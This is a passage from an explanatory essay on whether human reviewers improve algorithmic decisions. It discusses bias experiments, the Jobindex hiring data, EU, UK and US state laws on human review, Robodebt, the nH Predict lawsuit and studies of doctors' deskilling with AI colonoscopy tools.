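The professionals' own preferences mattered about as much with an algorithm as without one, so the result depended on whether they and the algorithm favoured the same group. The discriminatory algorithm's preference for men counteracted the professionals' preference for women, but its preference for Germans reinforced a preference many of them already had. An organisation could get a balanced result from two opposite biases, but only by chance.

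The effect of review also depended on the algorithm. The fair algorithm gave no weight to nationality, so German reviewers introduced a bias that was not in its recommendations. The discriminatory algorithm strongly favoured men, and reviewers weakened that preference by rejecting so many of its recommendations. They also rejected good recommendations, and did not choose better applicants than professionals who worked alone did.

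The incentives may partly explain why participants were not more suspicious of the discriminatory algorithm. Their pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed, and the discriminatory algorithm recommended better performers. In the lending task, the applicants it recommended would have repaid an average of 120 points on a loan of 100, compared with 115 for the fair algorithm's. In the hiring task, the applicants it recommended completed an average of 65 sums, compared with 61. Correcting the discrimination could therefore reduce a participant's pay.

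Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the algorithm. Telling reviewers that an algorithm discriminates seems to achieve little if nobody tells them to correct for it and their pay rewards something else. The experiment does not show what reviewers would have done if clearly instructed to treat men and women equally.

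### Can reviewers repair a biased system?

Defenders of human review may reply that reviewers can repair a biased system if they know where it fails. Evidence from Allegheny County partly supports this, because child-welfare hotline staff there made up for many wrongly low scores by using information that the fault had not affected. But they were compensating for missing data about individual families, not for a bias against a group.

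The most direct support on discrimination comes from *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), which compares an algorithm alone, recruiters alone and the two together. It covers 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. The algorithm, a language-based model, processes a job advertisement and a CV together and predicts how well they match. It listed 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters could use the list and then search the CV database themselves, or only search.

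The measure is the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted, divided by the share of men. A ratio of 0.8 means recruiters were 80% as likely to contact a woman as a man. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign.

| How Jobindex would choose or chose candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone, if Jobindex had contacted its top candidates automatically | 0.699 |
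| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list, all contacts | 0.854 |
| – contacts from the algorithm's list | 0.791 |
| – contacts from their own search afterwards | 0.876 |

Women were less likely than men to be contacted under every arrangement, but the gap was smallest when recruiters used the list and then searched. The difference between recruiters with and without the list is 0.041. (The paper's text gives 0.063, which matches the difference for contacts from the later search.)

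The comparison between recruiters with and without the list is weak evidence, because recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use it. Kaya and Bogers say this often depended on the industry and on how difficult the job seemed. The ratio varies greatly between occupations. It was 0.37 for telecommunications and data communication, and 3.19 for hairdressing and personal care. If recruiters tended to skip the list for jobs where they contacted few women anyway, the group that used it would look fairer even if the list made no difference.

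Comparing the algorithm's choices with the recruiters' choices on the same vacancies is safer. Where recruiters used the list, automatically contacting the algorithm's top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.710. The candidates recruiters picked from the list had a ratio of 0.791, so the recruiters' review reduced the disparity.

However, recruiters could have reduced the gap without noticing any bias. Suppose an algorithm recommends 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 equally qualified women. If reviewers reverse 20% of the acceptances and 20% of the rejections in both groups, they choose 56 men and 44 women. The gap falls from 20 people to 12, although the reviewers treated both groups identically and could have picked the cases at random. Random overrides would also replace many good candidates with worse ones. To show that reviewers had corrected the algorithm's mistakes, researchers would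 need to know whether the decisions they reversed were mostly wrong.

Jobindex cannot check this fully because it does not know whom employers hired, but it knows which candidates responded positively when recruiters contacted them. Vacancies with a higher ratio of women to men did not get fewer positive responses, so the recruiters do not seem to have achieved the smaller gap by choosing less interested candidates. But a candidate's interest in a job is weak evidence of whether she would do it well.

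Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters learned the algorithm's strengths and weaknesses, because those who used its list contacted a more balanced mix of candidates as the 27 months went on. But the algorithm's own recommendations for the same vacancies also became more balanced, although Jobindex never retrained it. Something other than the recruiters' learning, such as a change in the CVs or vacancies, must therefore account for part of the trend. This weakens what would otherwise be the best evidence for the defenders' reply. The search results also hid candidates' names, photos and gender, which would have made it harder for recruiters to correct the imbalance deliberately. Jobindex could test whether recruiters learned this way by choosing at random which vacancies come with a list, and by telling half of the recruiters the occupations where the algorithm most underrates women.

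## What does the law ask of the reviewer, and who answers for mistakes?

Few laws require an organisation to show that its reviewers make decisions more accurate or fairer. Most deal with whether a person took part in a decision and had the power to change it. This often determines whether the organisation has other duties, such as explaining the decision or hearing an appeal. If adding a reviewer removes those duties, an organisation has a reason to add one even if the reviewer never catches an error.

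The table gives the position of five laws in early December 2026.

| Law | Main requirement | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 (EU) | No significant decisions by automated means alone, with exceptions | Since May 2018 |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Safeguards for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement | Since February 2026 |
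| HB 2175 (Arizona) | A medical director reviews each denial of health cover that turns on medical necessity | Since July 2026 |
| SB26-189 (Colorado) | Notice, explanation and a chance of human review when an algorithm materially influences a decision | From 1 January 2027, but a court order restricts enforcement |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | High-risk systems that people can oversee effectively | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

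The AI Act became law in 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

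The word "solely" is hard to apply when one firm calculates a score and another acts on it. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after getting information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It also argued that it had not made any decision, because its customers choose whom to lend to.

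The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice was also concerned that borrowers would otherwise get no explanation, since the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision.

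By the same reasoning, a company that sells hiring scores could be making the decisions itself if its client's recruiter rejects nearly everyone who scores below 50. But the Court set no percentage for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement between the recruiter and the scores is ambiguous evidence, because a recruiter who reads every file and finds the scores right will leave much the same record as one who reads none.

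### What the reviewer must be able to do

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22 with more permissive rules. Firms can now automate most significant decisions, as long as they tell the people affected and allow them to make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The rules cover decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". The legislation does not define the phrase in detail, but it requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts.

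California's regulations on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027, are more specific. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. If she meets these conditions, the system falls outside the regulations. An employer can therefore avoid the duty to offer an opt-out or an appeal by giving its recruiter the right authority and information, without checking how well she uses them.

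Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. It also explicitly requires that these people be able to remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

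These are sensible conditions, and a recruiter who sees only a name and a score would not meet them. But Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and knowing about a bias is weak protection against it. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment accepted many wrong outputs even without time pressure.

Arizona's HB 2175 is narrower. A health insurer's medical director must individually review a claim or a request for treatment before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The insurer can still approve care automatically, so review can correct wrongful denials but not wrongful approvals. This makes sense if going without needed treatment harms a patient more than paying for unnecessary treatment harms an insurer. The Act sets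 no minimum time for each review, so an insurer could still assign more files than the director can read.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's SB26-189 makes it harder for organisations to avoid the law by adding a human reviewer. It covers technology whose output "materially influences" a decision about matters such as a job, a loan or insurance. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the law has no general exception for decisions a person reviews. Tools that only summarise or organise information for a reviewer are exempt, unless they produce something like a score or ranking that influences the result.

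The state's Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Matt Staney, a recruiting consultant, quotes the main ones in his newsletter article *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026). According to Staney, the rules presume that a score, rank or recommendation materially influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so.

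The rules include a hiring example in which a manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer can't rebut it if she simply hires the top name on a ranked list. Hiding the scores might not avoid the presumption. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) notes that an output may also count if the employer uses it to filter or narrow what the decision-maker considers. This would cover a recruiter who receives only the software's top 40 applicants, without their scores.

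The presumption fits the evidence that people's estimates move towards a number they have seen. The evidence an employer can use to rebut the presumption is less convincing, because a manager can interview someone for an hour and still have the score in mind. A rating she recorded before seeing the score would be better evidence, since anyone could check whether she changed it afterwards.

An employer can also show that the reviewer had the power to disagree by pointing to a single decision that went against the algorithm's output. But an employer that wanted more evidence of the reviewer's independence might encourage overrides for their own sake. If the software is usually right, most of those overrides will be wrong, and the firm's decisions will get worse.

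An employer that can't rebut the presumption has not necessarily done anything wrong, but it must explain the algorithm's role to a rejected applicant within 30 days. If she asks for human review, the employer must finish it within 45 days where this is commercially reasonable. Duane Morris' *Colorado's Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that the reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and Staney reports that the reviewer may not use AI assistance. A firm that refuses a review as commercially unreasonable must support that claim with specific evidence, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

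It is uncertain when these duties will be enforced. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, and the AI company xAI is challenging it in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the Act, and the Attorney General cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law believes the Act does not apply to state and local governments. If so, a private lender would have duties under the Act that a state welfare office would not.

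### Forty-one policies and little evidence

Governments have relied heavily on human oversight to make their own algorithms acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on such oversight. He found that 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

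Green argues that restrictions on solely automated decisions do little in courts and child-welfare agencies, because people there already make the final decision. Where the restrictions do apply, organisations may be able to avoid them by adding even a nominal reviewer. European and British regulators have tried to prevent this by warning that a token gesture or a rubber stamp does not count as human involvement. Green also objects to relying on human discretion, because people often override algorithms in the wrong cases and can add racial bias when they do.

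The policies that call for meaningful involvement don't define it precisely, but Green finds that it generally means reviewers should understand the system, consider all the relevant information and have the authority to disagree. Judges already have that authority. Explanations of the system's outputs have often failed to help reviewers find errors, and have sometimes made them trust wrong outputs more. Considering everything relevant is also hard because an algorithm can change what seems important. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations when they saw a risk score. A judge might therefore read the whole file and still give less weight to the defendant's family than she would have without the score.

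Green's conclusion that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms is too general. Allegheny County's hotline staff corrected many wrong scores, a result he mentions only briefly, and merchants at the car-parts retailer raised profits on products with growing sales. Much of his other evidence comes from experiments with people who had little practice. But lawmakers would still need evidence that the reviewers they rely on will resemble the hotline staff more than the bail judges. Green found no policy that required an agency to test this before using an algorithm.

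### Oversight as reassurance

He also objects that human oversight can make a bad algorithm seem safe enough to use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, in sentencing if they used their own discretion and the scores came with a list of warnings. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

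Green thinks this reasoning contradicts itself. A risk score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so if it may not change any, there is no reason to show it to judges. The contradiction is not quite complete, because the court did accept some uses, such as setting the conditions of supervision. But the court worried that the scores might be inaccurate or biased, and judicial discretion was a poor remedy unless judges could tell which scores were wrong.

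Officials can also praise an algorithm for being better than people and then defend it by pointing to the people who review it. Green gives the example of Austria's public employment service, which used an algorithm to help decide what support to offer job seekers. The agency promoted the algorithm as objective and precise, but when the public raised concerns, it described the algorithm as a "second opinion" that staff would check. Both descriptions could be true only if staff could recognise when the algorithm was wrong.

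Green thinks even perfect reviewers would not be enough. They could prevent errors, but some people object to police facial recognition because of the surveillance it makes possible, and better review would make the technology easier to defend. An employer could face a similar objection to software that infers applicants' personality from their faces, even if a recruiter corrected every mistake.

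### Proof before use

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and has passed rigorous tests, and that evidence supports its plan for human oversight. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Some American cities already have similar rules for surveillance technology. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments must publish a report on the technology, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's approval.

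The algorithm's permitted role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision requires. A well-tested algorithm could largely make decisions that follow fixed rules, perhaps with a person supervising. An untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot of discretion. In cases between these two, people would decide alone unless experiments showed that the algorithm improved their decisions. Green suggests that developers look for problems in cheap experiments with members of the public, then repeat the tests with the professionals who will use the system. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring the professionals, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

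Such tests could supply numbers that most current policies lack, such as the share of errors that reviewers correct and the share of correct outputs they reverse. The proposal also puts the burden of proof on the people who chose the algorithm. Colorado's rules do this only in part, because an employer there may have to prove that a manager's review was independent, but not that it improved the decision.

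However, Green is stricter with algorithms than with people. In the intermediate cases, officials can keep deciding alone without proof that they decide well, although statistical rules have often beaten experts. A fairer test would compare the existing process, the algorithm and the two together on the same cases. Experiments before adoption can't reveal faults that appear later, such as the zeros in Allegheny County's data, so monitoring is as important as approval. A private employer could run the same experiments, but it has no council to approve its plans, so somebody else would need the power to see the results and stop the system.

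### Why require review anyway?

Green does not want governments to remove oversight and let algorithms decide. There are also reasons to require human oversight that don't depend on whether reviewers raise average accuracy.

The right to a hearing does little good unless the person hearing the case can change the result. Laws can provide for such a reviewer on appeal, as Colorado's does, or before the decision, as Arizona's does. Reviewing cases only on appeal costs less, but it doesn't help people who never appeal, and a patient's treatment may already have stopped by the time a reviewer looks at her case. Review before a denial protects her without her having to ask for it.

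A duty to review also identifies someone whom a court or ombudsman can ask what she read, how long she had and why she agreed with the output. Her answers may reveal that her employer showed her only a score and gave her ten seconds to review it. If she is a doctor, she also has professional duties, and might refuse to sign denials she has not had time to read. This protection depends on whether she can refuse without losing her job.

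Reviewers can also catch uses that nobody tested. Suppose a manager starts choosing supervisors with a model built to predict how long call-centre workers stay. Tests on call-centre applicants would not reveal that the model does not account for experience of managing people, but a reviewer who knows what it was built for may notice. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight to address the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as from a system's intended use.

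The evidence for this last argument is mixed. The hotline staff compensated for a fault nobody had told them about, while most physicians in the heart-sound experiment missed a complete breakdown. A legal requirement to review is more useful if the organisation must also test its reviewers with known errors and report the results. These tests and reports would address much of Green's criticism, but not his objection to systems he thinks nobody should use.

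### Blame for the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a danger of making one person answerable. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails. The operator is closest to the accident, so people hold her responsible even if she had little control over what the system did. This protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

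One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but an indicator light led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators misunderstood what was happening in the reactor and took much of the blame, although the designers had given them a misleading display.

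Green describes a more recent case in Detroit, where police arrested a man after facial recognition software wrongly matched his face. All three companies behind the system blamed the way officers had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, officers would have to reject about 96 of every 100 matches to avoid pursuing the wrong person.

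The officers were still at fault, since the match was clearly wrong and they could have investigated further. Elish's idea does not excuse every operator, though the chief who gave a detective the tool may share the blame. Disciplining only the detective leaves the system in place for the next one. To decide how much blame a reviewer deserves, an employer or court needs to know what she could see, how much time she had and what would have happened to her if she had disagreed. Article 26 of the AI Act should help overseers, because an employer that has not given them the necessary training or authority has broken its own duty.

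### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government removes human checks. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used the scheme to reclaim welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The software used a fixed calculation, not machine learning. It compared the yearly income in a person's tax records with the income she had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. If the figures did not match and she did not supply better information, the software spread her yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

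This can create a false debt for anyone whose income changes during the year. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job, claims benefits and correctly reports that she earns nothing. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she had none. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), the software will calculate that she was overpaid A$200 in each of those 13 fortnights and owes A$2,600, when in fact she owes nothing.

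Before Robodebt, a compliance officer usually investigated such a mismatch and could obtain payroll records from the employer. The new scheme largely dropped this step and left recipients to explain the difference, often by finding payslips several years old. In the online version, launched in 2016, the software could calculate a debt without an officer examining the evidence. The agency went from making about 20,000 of these checks a year to starting about 20,000 a week at the scheme's peak.

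Some human checks remained, but they did not stop the scheme. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior officials in 2017 that it was producing false debts. In the same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against his rulings and continued to use averaging for other people. An appeal would have led to a published decision at a higher level. Carney's rulings helped the people whose cases he heard, but most recipients never heard about them.

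A Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not comply with social security law, but that the proposal put to Cabinet in 2015 did not disclose the problem. The ministers and senior officials it held responsible included Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister. It found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current or former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct.

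A reviewer who checked only the calculations would not have prevented the harm, because the sums were correct but the method was unlawful. The useful part of the old process was that an officer looked for the missing facts. Somebody senior also needed to act on the legal advice before the first letter was sent. In this case the official inquiry held the people who designed and approved the scheme responsible, but this took eight years. Until then, the consequences fell on welfare recipients, who had to disprove a debt or pay it. According to a 2021 Federal Court judgment, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

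### Did a physician decide?

The American case of nH Predict is harder to judge because no court has decided whether the main allegations are true. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, developed the tool to estimate how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital, by comparing her with about six million earlier patients. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the companies over care under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US government's health insurance for older people. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), they allege that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in violation of patients' insurance agreements. UnitedHealth has said that the tool helps to plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

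One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, written by a critic of the insurance industry, recounts that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The lawsuit alleges that the algorithm determined when his cover ended. The same article describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and staff who missed the target risked discipline.

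If that description is accurate, the staff had a strong reason to follow the algorithm whatever they thought of it. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Reviewers under such a target would have formal authority to disagree but would be penalised for using it. If the company later blamed individual staff for wrong denials, Elish's idea would be a reason to check whether they had been in this position.

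News stories about the lawsuit often give nH Predict an error rate of 90%. The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 were wrong. The error rate among all denials would be 0.18% if the other 99,800 were all right, and 90% if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the true rate could be well below 90%, but a high reversal rate is still a good reason to examine a sample of the unchallenged denials.

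In February 2025 the judge, John Tunheim, dismissed part of the case but allowed the claim for breach of contract to continue. According to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, by Becker's, the remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealthcare kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The families therefore have to show that the company broke this promise, but they don't have to prove that nH Predict was less accurate than a physician. A physician's signature on each denial might not prove that she made the decision, if she had no time to read the file or could not depart from the projected number of days. In a separate case against Cigna, another insurer, the plaintiffs allege that doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second.

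In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how it built nH Predict and whether it meant the tool to replace doctors. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, by Becker's, reports that the families won all or part of what they wanted in six of seven categories. The order entitles them to evidence but is not a finding that the company did anything wrong. UnitedHealth has since asked to add a new defence based on the rates that insurers file with regulators. The families argue in Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed on 17 August, that the request came more than a year too late. At the end of September the court had not held a trial or decided whether the two families could represent other patients in a class action.

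## What happens to human judgement as systems do more of the work?

Most of the studies described so far treat reviewers' skills as fixed. Years of using an algorithm may change those skills, because reviewers get less practice at the work they check. They may also have more to check, since software produces results faster than people do.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the loss of practice in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the control of industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which includes watching the system and taking over when it fails. But people learn to run a plant by running it. An operator who has only watched for years will be out of practice, and she has to take over when something unusual has happened and the work is hardest. Better automation makes this worse, because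 rarer failures give her even less practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the result by saying that automation leaves people least prepared for the cases in which they are needed most.

Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand. The plant relied on skills they had learned that way, which later operators would have no chance to acquire. Allegheny County's hotline staff were a similar first generation, because they had decided cases before they had a score.

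Two testable predictions follow from her argument. People who work with automation should get worse at working without it, and people who start their careers with it should never become as good at doing the work unaided as those who learned without it.

### Colonoscopies on days without AI

The best-known test of the first prediction comes from doctors who examine the colon with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and hospitals judge them by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced an image-recognition tool in late 2021. The tool marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, it switched on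 automatically on some dates and off on others. This let the researchers compare examinations without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done on "off" days in the three months after.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience, so they had learned the job before they started using the tool.

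The trial chose the days with and without AI by date, but it did not randomly assign doctors to work with the tool or never see it. Anything else that changed at the centres that winter could therefore have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points to workload. The study included 795 examinations from before the tool was introduced and 1,382 from after, some with AI and some without. The true increase was probably larger, because the second figure leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre, which were treated as a period for getting used to the tool. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more growths whether or not they had ever used AI.

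Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, which would have helped test this explanation. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but Zhou thinks other differences between the patients probably remained.

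The fall may also matter less to patients than its size suggests. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination before and after (0.062 and 0.063). They found cancer in six patients before and eight after, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. Another experiment, which Zhou describes, found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when such a tool was on. A doctor used to waiting for a box to appear may search less actively when the tool is off. Budzyń and Romańczyk described the result to The Hospitalist as "a genuine change in behavior", which is consistent with either a change of habit or a loss of skill. Patients are worse off either way, but a changed habit should be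 easier to reverse than a lost skill.

### When the tool goes away

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested thirteen Norwegian doctors without AI, then with a tool similar to the one in the Polish study, then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian trial measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres, which does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

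| | Poland, 19 doctors | Norway, 6 experienced doctors | Norway, 7 less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies performed before the study | More than 2,000 each | More than 1,000 each | 100 to 1,000 each |
| Second measurement without AI | On "off" days, while still using the tool on others | After the tool was removed | After the tool was removed |
| Detection rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
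| Detection rate without AI afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means doctors were less likely to find a growth after using AI. Neither Norwegian group changed significantly. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

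Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the two results are compatible. Given the interval for the experienced Norwegians, a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely, but a smaller one would fit both studies.

However, the experienced Norwegians had not found more polyps with the tool than without it. They may have paid little attention to it and so had little reason to lose skill. The less experienced group did rely on it to some extent, since their detection rate rose to 39.5% while it was on. But they were still learning, and ordinary progress could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI. Three of the seven also performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase.

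Pedersen and colleagues describe another study, by Okumura and colleagues, that conflicts more directly with the Polish result. It followed doctors for three years and found that their detection without AI did not decline after the tool was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, while the weaker ones did not clearly change. Over three years, though, doctors could also have improved for unrelated reasons.

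Direct evidence of deskilling in medicine is thin. The search reported in *Augmentation or erosion?* found only the Polish study. Longer lists of evidence often include other effects. For example, a review by Heudel, summarised in Human-AI Coevolution's *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, counts a 12% rise in false alarms when radiologists received wrong AI prompts. This is automation bias while using the tool, not a decline in what the radiologists could do without it. An American College of Physicians position paper, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in September 2026, treats deskilling as an ethical risk for which physicians themselves are responsible, according to Epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026). The position paper offers ethical guidance rather than a measurement, so it does not strengthen the evidence.

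Bainbridge's argument is about people who watch a system for years, rather than people who get occasional help for three months. An older study of accountants comes closer to that situation. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, published it in 2018 and described it in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). The accountants had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covered only one group, but they had lost whole procedures, which extra effort on the day would not have restored.

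### Does it matter if a skill disappears?

People have lost many skills to technology without regretting it. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, asks "so what?" about such losses in Rosenbluth's Spanish-language New York Times article, *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* His example is the stethoscope. Many doctors would struggle to examine a heart and lungs without one, as their predecessors did before it was invented, and nobody thinks they should practise doing so.

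A surgeon's example is closer to Bainbridge's problem because it concerns a skill people needed when the technology failed. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade of the MetroHealth System, who used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen and repair the problem if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

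The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad, who wrote an editorial on the Polish study, replies in Rosenbluth's article that AI differs from such tools because people need to supervise it for as long as it is in use. Developers train an algorithm on data from a particular time, so somebody has to notice if its performance declines as patients, equipment or clinical practice change.

Ahmad's reply is convincing for skills that a review depends on. If a hospital keeps a doctor in the room to find growths that the tool has missed, she must be able to find them without the tool's help. But it can let her forget how to calculate a drug dose by hand if a second, independent program checks every dose. Chehade's story shows that technology may eventually remove the need for a fallback, but surgeons needed the old skill until that happened, and an organisation cannot know how long it will take.

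### Where the next reviewers come from

The second prediction, that people who start with automation will never become as good, is now called "never-skilling". OnlineMedEd's *Deskilling, Never-Skilling, Mis-Skilling* defines this as failing to develop a basic skill because AI performed the task first, and distinguishes it from "mis-skilling", in which a doctor absorbs a tool's errors into her own reasoning. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston hospital, said in The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* (2025) that some medical schools had considered banning AI in the first years of training.

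In the hiring example, this could happen without anybody deciding to stop training people. In the human-centred version, a new recruiter reads all 1,000 applications for each vacancy, so she has read 10,000 after ten vacancies. In the algorithm-centred version, she receives only the 30 exceptions for each vacancy and would need more than 330 vacancies to read as many. She also never sees an ordinary strong application beside an ordinary weak one. If the firm later asks her to judge whether the software is still choosing well, she will have little idea what a good result looks like.

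Fern Halper, an industry analyst, makes a similar claim about call centres in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. Software takes the routine calls and passes the difficult ones to a person, but junior staff used to learn to handle difficult calls by taking routine ones. Rinta-Kahila expects the same problem in programming, accounting and law.

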